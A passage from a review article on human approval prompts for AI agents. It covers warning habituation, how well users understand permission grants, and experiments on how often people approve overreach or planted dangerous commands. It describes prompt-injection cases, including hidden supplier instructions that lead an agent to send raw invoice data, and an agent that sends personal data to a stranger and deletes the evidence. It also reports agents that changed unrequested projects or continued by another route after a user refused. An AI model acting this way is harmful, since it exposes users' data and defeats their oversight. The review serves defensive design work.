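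Vance and colleagues extended this to a working week, scanning the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings that always looked the same, four times each. They saw another 20 in four variations: with a symbol, with a red background, with a jiggling motion, or growing in size. Brain activity and eye movements both showed attention falling within each day and across the week, and it only partly recovered overnight. Attention to the varied warnings fell more slowly.

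Nobody sees warnings at that rate in ordinary life, and less attention doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. So the team ran a second experiment, on people's own phones. They built an app store and asked students to install and rate three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store showed the app's permissions. The students had instructions to reject any app that asked for one of four things:

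- charging purchases to their credit card
- deleting their photos
- recording from the microphone at any time
- selling their browsing data

The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. At the start, they rejected 87 percent of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent, while those whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76 percent.

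Poor understanding is unlikely to explain this decline. The students had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions before they began, and at the end they rated these permissions as highly concerning.

Another possible explanation is that students concluded the warnings didn't matter because nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. Vance and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but students whose warnings changed in appearance also came to no harm, and they stayed more careful than the others, although their caution still declined. The participants were young people doing an assigned task, and the four permissions were invented, so the exact percentages may not apply to other users.

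*The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had become used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings, even though they could consciously tell the two apart. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different from notifications or required a different kind of response.

### What may carry over to agents

None of these studies involved an AI agent, so applying them to approval prompts is a matter of inference.

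Repetition is the problem most likely to carry over to agents. The students' adherence fell even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day, and an agent that asks for approval before every consequential step could easily exceed that. Agents also send harmless messages, such as notices that a task is finished. If these look like approval cards, users may pay less attention to the cards too.

Harmful requests are also likely to be rarer with agents. In the app store experiment, more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the students had frequent reasons to stay alert. Most of an agent's prompts will be for actions the user wants. If one prompt in 500 were harmful (an invented figure), a user who approved everything would be right 499 times out of 500 and might not discover the one mistake for weeks. Agent prompts are therefore much more like Chrome's old SSL warning,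 which had many false alarms, than like a malware warning.

Users of AI agents may also misjudge what they are allowing, as Android users did. Someone who connects her email so that an agent can sort newsletters may not know whether the agent needs separate permission to send messages. Approval prompts can be clearer because they can describe one concrete action. "Book this car for $40" is easier to understand than the Android permission "Read phone state and identity".

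Users' motives are less comparable between browser warnings and agent prompts. Someone who turns back from a browser warning loses access to one page and may find what she wanted elsewhere. Someone using an agent wants a task finished, and denying a step may leave her without a ride to the airport, which could make her more willing to approve. But she also knows what she asked for and can compare the proposed action with it, while few people have anything to compare a faulty certificate with.

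Chrome's most successful change, making the button for the safer choice bright blue, may be the hardest for makers of AI agents to copy. Chrome's designers knew which choice was safer, but an agent often asks for permission because the software can't tell whether the user wants the action. If every permission prompt highlighted "Deny", it would get in the way of mostly legitimate steps, and users would soon learn to look for the other button. Makers could highlight "Deny" only when a check has found a specific reason for concern, such as a recipient whose address came from a stranger's newsletter.

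## Do people understand what they are asked to approve?

To answer an approval prompt well, a user may need to understand three things: what the agent can access, what this particular action will do, and what the consequences of approving it are, including whether they can undo the action and what else their approval covers.

Few studies have tested people's understanding directly, with questions that have right answers. Most ask people how well they think they understand, as Yan did, or watch where they get confused, but self-ratings can be misleading. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), ten people with no background in computing went through a guided security check of an AI assistant. Afterwards they had a more concrete idea of the risks. They said they had thought they understood the risks fairly well before the check, but no longer felt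 confident claiming complete understanding.

### What the agent can reach

The best evidence on whether people understand requests to link an app to an account comes from a survey in *OAuthHub* (2026), which covered ordinary apps rather than AI agents. The paper proposes a tool that passes on only the data an app needs. OAuth is the standard behind most screens for linking an app to an account. The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States and excluded four who failed an attention check. They showed the remaining 96 requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability to connect to a Google account, and asked what data each app would then be able to access. For Uber, the options were all emails, only emails with travel information, only flight details extracted from emails, and all emails received from Uber.

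When shown Google's ordinary screen, 94 percent of participants correctly chose "all emails" for Uber, 97 percent answered correctly for Zoom, and 91 percent did for Notability. Android users in the older study did far worse on their permissions, but their test was harder. Suspecting the worst may explain part of the newer survey's high scores, since the broadest option was always right for Google's screen. It can't explain all of them, because between 87 and 97 percent correctly chose the narrower answer when a screen offered an app only limited data.

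People can therefore understand a connection grant when somebody asks them to look at it, but the survey doesn't show that they look when they are hurrying to set something up. Its questions also covered only what an app could see. Zoom's request included permission to edit and delete calendar events. One participant worried about the mistakes Zoom might make, but nobody tested whether the others had noticed this permission.

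No study appears to have asked the same questions of people connecting an AI agent. The results may not apply to them, because Uber wants the mail only to find travel bookings, while an agent can use the same access for anything its user requests or an attacker slips into its instructions. Someone could correctly answer "all of my emails" and still not foresee that the agent might forward one.

Many participants disliked the broad access once they understood it. In the Zoom case, 42.5 percent said they were unlikely to grant it, compared with 12 percent when the app would receive only limited data. These figures are stated intentions, and few people had faced the choice with an AI product. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) found that 15.6 percent of 763 people who used chatbots in their leisure time had given one access to another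 program, and 5.8 percent had given one access to their email.

For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Chinese about what they thought web agents collect. All had used products such as Manus, Operator or AutoGLM. Many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared with other companies. Some supposed that their data was used for training or stayed on the company's servers, but had no evidence either way. They hadn't read the privacy policies, and one said he had neither the time nor the expertise to judge them.

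The researchers count it as a mistake that some participants thought an agent could collect company files stored on their laptops, but whether this is a mistake depends on the product. An agent in a cloud browser can't open such files unless the user uploads them, but Claude Cowork can if the user selects their folder. Someone who switches agents could carry over a belief that was true of the previous agent but isn't true of the new one.

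Participants worried most about screenshots, which is reasonable because many web agents work from images of the page. But some agents read the page's underlying code, which can contain personal information that never appears on the screen. A user who assumes the agent sees only what she sees would underestimate what it can access. The 15 participants, 14 of them men, all had degrees, so they were probably at least as well informed as the average user.

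*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) reports that users of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail, also thought about risk in terms of access. They thought they settled it at installation, when they chose which files, credentials and networks the agent could reach. One ran the agent on a rented server to keep it away from his own files, a sound precaution that takes skills most people don't have.

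### What this action will do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people understand approval prompts. One of its examples shows how hard this can be. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name doesn't reveal that it contains the raw rows. The request is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

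Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged 12 requests from simulated tasks involving email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four prompt designs.

| What the prompt showed | Comprehension answers correct | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 57.1% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
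| The exact details of the action | 67.9% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 76.7% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 81.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the conventional short prompt, people got more than two fifths of the comprehension questions wrong and approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts in a log. The last design added only a sentence connecting those facts, which said that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. That sentence seems to have helped a little more, but with 20 people per design the difference is uncertain. The estimated effect on comprehension ranges from 4.1 points worse than the log to 14.8 points better.

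These participants had been told to review requests and had no task of their own to finish, so they probably paid more attention than a user at home would. Even so, they got nearly one answer in five wrong with the best design. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved just as many with the consequence sentence as with the log, 7 of 30 in each case.

Prompts that describe a technical operation are even harder to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports, mostly from developers, of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Knowing how to program doesn't help much if the prompt omits the dangerous part. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

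### Signing in and handing over control

Agents sometimes ask the user to do something herself. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which has since become part of ChatGPT. The participants often used chatbots but had never used an agent. In hour-long video sessions, each thought aloud while attempting two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and working out how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

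Most participants completed the tasks reasonably well, which the researchers had chosen to be easy. They still ran into five kinds of difficulty:

- The agents didn't behave as people expected, so people were unsure what to ask for or what their own part was.
- The agents presumed trust they hadn't earned, for instance by asking people to sign in to their accounts.
- They didn't adapt to how closely different people wanted to be involved, and some people missed a pause or stop button.
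- They produced more text than people could follow, and people struggled to put their own wishes into words.
- They didn't recognise when they were stuck or had got something wrong.

The clearest misunderstanding concerned a button labelled "Take Over". Operator had no slide-making function of its own, so it tried to use Google Slides and repeatedly asked participants to take over its browser and sign in. They were supposed to log in and then return control, but some thought they had to make the slides themselves. One complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Another participant didn't want to give the agent their Google account details.

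In this case the misunderstanding caused only delay and frustration. The opposite error would be more serious. A user may understand that she only has to sign in, but not that the agent will be working inside her account once she hands back control. Signing in is in effect another connection grant, but no permissions screen lists what it covers. Shome and colleagues didn't ask people what they thought the agent could do after they had signed in, and nobody else seems to have tested this.

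Participants also misread failures. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one technical error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many people didn't notice or blamed the website, their own computer or themselves. Shome and colleagues still recorded high average usability scores, from about 70 to 91 out of 100 depending on the agent and the task, so people can like a product and get what they wanted from it without knowing what it is doing.

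The study was small, its participants were mostly young Americans, and it tested versions of the agents that are now outdated. Newer models probably get stuck less often, but developers still have to explain to users who is in control and what a login allows.

### What people with technical training can see

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied software practitioners, who might be expected to understand agents best. It reports interviews with 18 of them, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115. The participants used agents that write code, change files and run commands, such as Claude Code and Codex.

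In the survey, 73 percent of respondents said they fully understood how their agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One said he could "only understand the output". Participants judged agents by what they could see. Among survey respondents, 74 percent reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67 percent checked its logs or the reasoning it displayed. They knew less about how the agent chose its steps, what it did with their data, and when it decided to ask permission. One interviewee said of sub-agents, which an agent starts to work in parallel, that "you can't really perceive" what they are doing. Almost 63 percent of survey respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed.

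Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully and 34 percent said they skimmed them. About a third checked which file a request named.

This suggests that technical knowledge doesn't remove the blind spot, because the information isn't on anyone's screen. Ordinary users probably have the same blind spot and fewer ways to work around it. A programmer can compare two versions of a file, read a log, or restore yesterday's copy, but someone whose agent has tidied their mailbox has no equally easy way to find out what is missing.

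People without technical training may understand some prompts as well as programmers do. Programmers often have to judge commands, while a consumer agent may ask whether to send an itinerary to the user's sister. The user knows her sister, and knowledge of software would not help her decide. The study included no ordinary users, and it recorded what practitioners said about their understanding without testing it.

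The practitioners' caution is also hard to generalize to consumers. About 59 percent of the practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. They can easily refuse because a coding agent can usually do its work without their email, but a consumer who wants an agent to sort her inbox has to give it access.

### What follows from saying yes

There is least evidence about what people think they have agreed to once the prompt is gone. No study appears to have tested whether users of consumer agents know how long an approval lasts, which later actions "Always allow" will cover, or which actions they can undo. Research on related questions gives reasons to doubt that they do.

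When a user lets an agent connect to an account, that permission stays active after the user approves it. In Security Point Break's *the app you forgot about is still reading your email* (2026), Aaron Parecki, who has worked on OAuth for years, says that these grants "tend to last a very long time" because designers wanted to spare users repeated prompts. This is convenient for people who use an agent daily, but someone who tried it once in spring may have forgotten by autumn that it can still read her email.

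Chatbot users also misjudge what their settings do. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites an earlier study in which many participants misunderstood what happens when they delete their data or opt out of its use for training. A user who expects "delete" to erase everything the company has received may share more than she otherwise would.

People also consent without understanding. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which people read a privacy policy and took a quiz on it. With the most successful format, which recapped the policy in slides, 41.7 percent of people reached the 80 percent pass mark on their first attempt. When people could continue regardless of their score, 97.3 percent of those below the pass mark still consented. Privacy policies are much longer than approval prompts, and participants in an experiment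 may see little reason to refuse, but the result shows that a recorded "yes" is weak evidence of understanding. When Ma and colleagues made people review the policy and retake the quiz, two thirds improved. Users might tolerate such a quiz once, before connecting a bank account, but requiring one before every email would be unreasonable.

One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had changed others too. The agent had permission to make those changes but hadn't been asked to. Another interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusal. A "Deny" button may block only one command or any attempt to do the same thing, and users can't know which unless the product makes it clear.

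### Is it enough to judge the consequences?

One could argue that users don't need to understand the mechanisms behind a request. Someone ordering a car to the airport doesn't have to know which tool the agent calls or which model wrote the permission prompt. On this view, confusion about browsers, tokens and sub-agents shouldn't matter if makers describe the outcome well.

Users seem to want something like this. Cheng and colleagues, the Apple team that reviewed nine agents, used their review to map out design questions, then refined the map with eight practitioners. They then had 20 employees of a large technology company type commands to what looked like a browser agent but was actually a researcher in another room. On a holiday rental or shopping site, participants encountered an ambiguous request, the agent getting stuck, the agent choosing the wrong option, a purchase, and an attempt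 to contact another person.

They wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible, such as making a purchase they couldn't cancel, and before calling customer service for them. Few wanted to follow every click, because they would save no time if they had to watch. Several distinguished between levels of risk. One thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but would hesitate over larger sums. Another wanted more explanation on an unfamiliar site even when little was at stake. Some wanted to see a plan beforehand with the risky steps marked. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees also wanted control over payments and other sensitive steps but didn't want to be involved in routine ones.

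These are preferences, and the people in the Apple study already knew something about agents. Following these preferences could also mean asking for approval too late. One participant wanted to hear nothing until the final click, after the agent had logged in and entered the payment details. Refusing the purchase at that point wouldn't undo the login or take the card number back from the site. People may overlook these earlier steps because they see only the purchase as having consequences and everything before it as preparation.

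The reply is therefore right about most of the technical details but not all of them. Users can ignore how an agent calls a tool, but they need to know where an attachment came from, whether a login will persist, and who else receives their data, because those details determine the consequence. Hossain and colleagues' results also give no reason to replace the details with a friendly summary. Their best prompt combined the sentence about the consequence with the exact action, the user's instruction and the history, and nobody tested that sentence alone.

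They propose that a prompt should repeat the user's original restriction word for word, show the exact action as the software has recorded it, state the combined effect, link each claim to evidence, and mark any gaps. Salerno and colleagues would add whether and how the user can undo the action. The prompt should also state how long the approval lasts and what else it covers, since Michael and Roesner found that even a prompt that addressed this could mislead.

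For the newsletters, such a card might read as follows (the wording and the 30 days are invented):

> Move 200 messages to the trash? You asked me to "clear out my newsletters." Twelve of these are from your airline, and one is a booking confirmation for Friday. You can restore them for 30 days. This approval covers only these messages.

She could judge that statement in a few seconds without knowing anything about agents, but it is difficult to produce. If the agent had recognised the booking confirmation, it probably wouldn't have proposed deleting it, and an agent that mistook the message for a newsletter would describe it as one on the card. The statement therefore has to come from something other than the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues used separate software that recorded each step and traced where every file came from. In a test with 120 violations, it detected 89 percent.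 For the rest, the user would have seen either no warning or a notice that the software couldn't tell.

Showing the user plain facts can be safer than showing an interpretation. Ordinary software can list who sent the 200 messages and how many came from each sender, without deciding which ones matter. Seeing an airline listed among the shops and magazines might be enough to make the user check the messages.

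## How often do people approve actions they did not ask for?

In Yan's experiment, people from outside the software industry approved 40 to 67 percent of prompts for actions that went beyond their request, depending on how the assistant handled permission. This is the most direct evidence on ordinary users, because Yan decided in advance which actions the task needed and recorded how each person answered prompts for actions it didn't need.

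### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, an online research platform, on 4 and 5 August 2026, and paid them $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. After exclusions that Yan had specified beforehand, 113 people remained. All supervised the same scripted assistant through 18 actions set over one day: sorting mail and appointments in the morning, getting to the airport in the afternoon and finishing the travel plans in the evening. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride, replying to a dinner host and deleting a duplicate itinerary, served the day's goals, and the other seven were overreach.

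The participants worked under one of three designs:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action themselves.
- 44 people had an automatic reviewer. It let eight actions run and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Yan generated these decisions before the study, so everyone in this group saw the same ten prompts.
- 35 people set standing rules before the day began. They chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time, ran without a prompt.

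The prompts described each action in plain words, including the amount, recipient or data involved, and didn't recommend an answer. Participants therefore didn't have to decipher tool names, which removed one of the main reasons for mistaken approvals.

### What people approved

| Overreach action | Approving every action | Automatic reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88.2%) | 37 of 44 (84.1%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
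| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 22 of 44 (50.0%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 16 of 44 (36.4%) | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (20.6%) | 13 of 44 (29.5%) | 15 of 31 (48.4%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 17 of 44 (38.6%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
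| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 19 of 44 (43.2%) | 17 of 23 (73.9%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The last column has fewer prompts because people with standing rules saw one only if their own rule told the assistant to ask.

The call to the airport, which is free and which many travellers would welcome, raises all three averages. Without it, the approval rates fall to 32.4, 39.8 and 60.7 percent. But even among people who answered every prompt, about a third let the assistant permanently delete a work document or read their private messages, though they had asked for neither.

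The automatic reviewer mostly removed harmless prompts, so seven of the ten that remained were for overreach. Yan had also told the people who saw these ten that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. They were still no stricter than the people who answered all 18 prompts.

### Most of the rules said "ask"

Yan found that people were less protected when they set their own rules in advance. The design with standing rules blocked 97 of 245 overreach actions (40 percent), compared with 60 percent when people had to approve each action and 54 percent with the automatic reviewer.

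| Standing rules compared with | Difference in overreach blocked, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | −20.1 | −32.1 to −8.1 |
| Automatic reviewer | −14.5 | −25.8 to −3.2 |

These differences are adjusted for the mix of actions and the order in which people saw them. A confidence interval gives the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. Neither interval includes zero, but only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

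Participants rarely used the rules to decide in advance. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Participants therefore still had to make decisions during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

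Choosing "ask" is understandable when a category is as broad as "spend money". "Never" would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport, and the "never" rules that people did set blocked 11 actions the task required. In the private information category, every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the task required. Ten people chose "never" for that category and 23 chose "ask", although they couldn't have known in advance which actions would come up.

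Standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But people with standing rules spent 129 seconds on rules and prompts together, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved every action, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups, so no group blocked overreach simply by refusing everything.

Participants also reported feeling similarly high control under all three designs, so a company that asked users only whether they felt in control would not have noticed that one design let through more overreach.

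### Did people want these actions?

Yan defined overreach by the task, so participants may have welcomed some of the extras they approved, such as insurance for $12. At the end of the session, Yan listed the actions that had run and asked participants whether each was fine, not what they wanted, or something they were unsure about. The answers would help separate welcome extras from regretted ones, but the paper doesn't report them.

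Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions by an assistant, such as buying an optional pass or reading private messages without being asked. In the group with standing rules, 56 of the later overreach prompts concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have reconsidered when a vague "optional add-on" turned into insurance at a stated price, but the result still suggests, indirectly, that people were not simply approving what they had wanted all along.

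Recruitment is another weakness. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was small. These later recruits could have differed from the others, so Yan repeated the analysis with the 94 people from the original random assignment. The gap was larger in this sample, at 25.0 points compared with approving every action and 19.0 points compared with the automatic reviewer. The late recruitment is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but only 16 of the 94 people had set rules, which is too few to measure the gap precisely.

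The approval rate of 66.8 percent is harder to interpret than the blocking rates, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, and they were probably the most likely to refuse. Even if participants had refused all 46 overreach actions for which they saw no prompt, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54 percent, which is still more than in either of the other groups. This selection therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, and the experiment can't show what explains the rest. People who had just set rules may have felt protected by them, or may have read a prompt as a sign that the system was following their instructions.

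The money and the timesheet were also imaginary, and in one of the older browser studies people were more careful when they used their own passwords, so real users might refuse more often. But they might also refuse less often, because these participants had no other task to distract them and the opening questions had just alerted them to purchases and posts that nobody had requested. The 40 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often people approve such actions at home, but it shows that people often approve actions they did not ask for even when the prompt describes them plainly.

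### The chance of at least one approval

A user doesn't face just one such prompt. Suppose she approves each overreach prompt with probability 0.403, the rate among people who approved every action, and her answers are independent of each other. By the same formula as for repeated attacks, the chance that she approves at least one of five is

1 − (1 − 0.403)⁵ = 1 − 0.597⁵ ≈ 0.92

or about 92 percent. Without the airport call, the rate per prompt is 0.324 and the chance is about 86 percent.

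The 92 percent estimate assumes that a user's decisions are independent, which is doubtful because some users approve requests more readily than others. At the extreme, 40.3 percent of users would approve everything and the rest nothing. The chance that a randomly chosen user approves at least one overreach action would then be 40.3 percent, whether the agent asked five times or fifty. Real users fall between this extreme and independence, so 92 percent is probably too high for five requests that users are equally likely to approve. Habituation could raise the chance, since users who pay less attention with each prompt become more likely to approve later ones.

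The calculation also treats all approvals alike. In the group with standing rules, 33 of 35 people approved at least one overreach action, but 31 of them approved the call to the airport, which makes the total less alarming. Estimating the harm would require a separate probability for each kind of action and some measure of how much each harms the user.

### What a 93 percent approval rate can show

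Software developers approve a much larger share of prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93 percent of them. Anthropic's more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic takes such rates as a sign of approval fatigue.

That may be right, but the rate alone can't establish it, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. Let h be the share of prompts that are harmful, a the share of harmless prompts that the user approves, and b the share of harmful prompts that she approves. Then

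approval rate = (1 − h) × a + h × b

A user who reviews every prompt perfectly and one who doesn't read them can have the same approval rate. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 70 are harmful and a careful user refuses exactly those, so she approves 93 percent. In another set of 1,000, only 10 are harmful and a careless user refuses 7 percent of all prompts at random. The careless user also approves 93 percent, but lets through about nine of the ten harmful actions.

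A reviewer can check requests carefully and still approve nearly all of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that an automatic reviewer at OpenAI approved about 99 percent of the requests it received in the company's own work. The rate was high because nearly all of those requests were acceptable. In separate tests with synthetic cases, the same reviewer refused 90.3 percent of actions that went too far and 99.3 percent of a set of prompt injections.

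Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for the work ahead, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that users push back when they have something worth reading, and it gives Anthropic a better argument than the approval rate itself. But a programmer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach, so some of the difference may only reflect how often plans need changing.

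To judge whether people review requests carefully, researchers need to know how often people approve requests known to be harmful and how often they refuse harmless ones. It would also help to know whether people take longer over risky requests and whether they later undo or regret their approvals.

### Planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in the session and about 5 percent when testers had answered 50 or more prompts.

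The decline looks like fatigue, though people who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to explain why it was making automatic review the default. Even so, 86 percent is a very high approval rate for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

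Results from a browser game are less gloomy. Players supervised a coding agent against the clock and approved or denied its commands, about a third of which were threats. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's creator analysed about 40,000 plays with 409,000 decisions and found that players missed one threat in three on average.

Players were best at recognising obviously destructive commands, such as one to erase the whole disk, and missed only 11.7 percent of them. They missed 35 percent of the commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as one to read a file of passwords. The most deceptive commands ran a project script with a familiar name. Players approved the worst of these 64.7 percent of the time, although the history just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

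Players in the game also blocked safe actions. They blocked one harmless settings change 59 percent of the time, and 45 percent of the time they stopped the agent from deleting old files that it could easily recreate. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, so some players who seemed vigilant were refusing many safe commands too. Another 7 percent approved every prompt.

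Anyone could play, many players probably came from a forum for programmers, and players lost only points and a few seconds for a wrong answer. The creator doesn't present the results as an academic study. The results are most useful for comparing kinds of threats, since the same players faced them under the same conditions.

Set side by side, the experiments suggest why their results differ so much.

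| Experiment | Who answered | Prompts that were harmful or outside the task | Share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | People outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Yan, automatic reviewer | People outside the software industry | 7 of 10 | 46% |
| scalex.dev's game | Anyone who chose to play | About 1 in 3 | About 33% |
| Anthropic's testers | Paid testers in a coding study | 1 per session | 86% |

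Players of the game knew that threats were coming and faced one every few seconds. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, without a warning. People may find it much harder to stay alert for something rare, though the comparison can't prove this because the participants, tasks and penalties also differed. Everyday use of a consumer agent, where harmful requests are also likely to be rare, resembles the last row more than the others. Yan's participants saw overreach so often that their approval rates may underestimate how often real users approve it.

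### What developers say about their own care

Surveys can show how many people admit to approving actions without close review, but they can't measure how many harmful requests people approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, from running destructive commands to opening files that contain passwords. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The most common was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36 percent. Consumer agents do much of their work through such connections.

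Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others. A programmer can read the finished code without learning that the agent opened a password file while writing it. A consumer who checks only that her car is booked may likewise not learn what the agent read to book it.

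Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more. A publicity campaign about risky agents therefore looks like a weak remedy, although the finding doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless.

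Developers react to overreach when they notice it. Of those surveyed, 51 percent said they stepped in because an agent had changed more than they requested, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3 percent said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 20.6 percent said they approved by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so they probably understate how often people approve requests without reading them.

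### Giving approval in advance

Most of Yan's participants left each decision until the action came up. Developers with long experience of prompts often approve actions in advance. Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Nearly all of these rules were so broad that they effectively allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

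Experienced users seem more likely to approve actions automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent whose mistakes are visible and reversible, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent a message to a stranger.

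The difference from Yan's participants may come from the number of prompts. They answered at most 18, while a programmer may face hundreds in a day, so an ordinary user who now prefers "ask" might not do so after a few months with an agent that prompts often. Some users who let an agent act without asking have had their files damaged. They account for 80 of the 290 reports of file damage collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

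This also makes it risky for a product to learn from past approvals. Yan suggests that an agent could notice when a user repeatedly approves similar actions, such as messages to the same person, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A rule allowing messages to the user's sister is probably safe, because the user can easily judge it. But if software treated every quick "Allow" as a considered choice, it would give the most freedom to agents whose users had stopped reading the prompts.

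## Do warnings help people notice that an agent has been misled?

In Yan's experiment, the prompts accurately described each extra action, and people only had to decide whether they wanted it. A hijacked agent may instead return finished work, such as a shortlist of job candidates or a comparison of fares, that looks normal but serves somebody else. The user then has to notice that something is wrong before she can refuse anything. Security warnings help somewhat, but in the main experiment on agents, people missed three quarters of the attacks even with the most effective warning.

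### Nine misled agents

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, recruited 303 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave each of them three tasks with an AI agent. There were nine tasks in all. In every one, the agent's work was flawed because the researchers had tampered with the agent or with the material it read. For example:

- An agent writing cover letters spelled "University" as "Universität" because of invisible text in a job advertisement.
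- An agent preparing a medical report exaggerated a patient's depression score.
- An agent comparing rides added $10 to one company's fare, which made a competitor look cheaper.
- A mail agent sent personal information to a stranger and then deleted the evidence.
- A secretary agent mentioned the user's recent heart surgery in a flight booking. No outsider had to plant an instruction for this, so it is closer to overreach than to hijacking.

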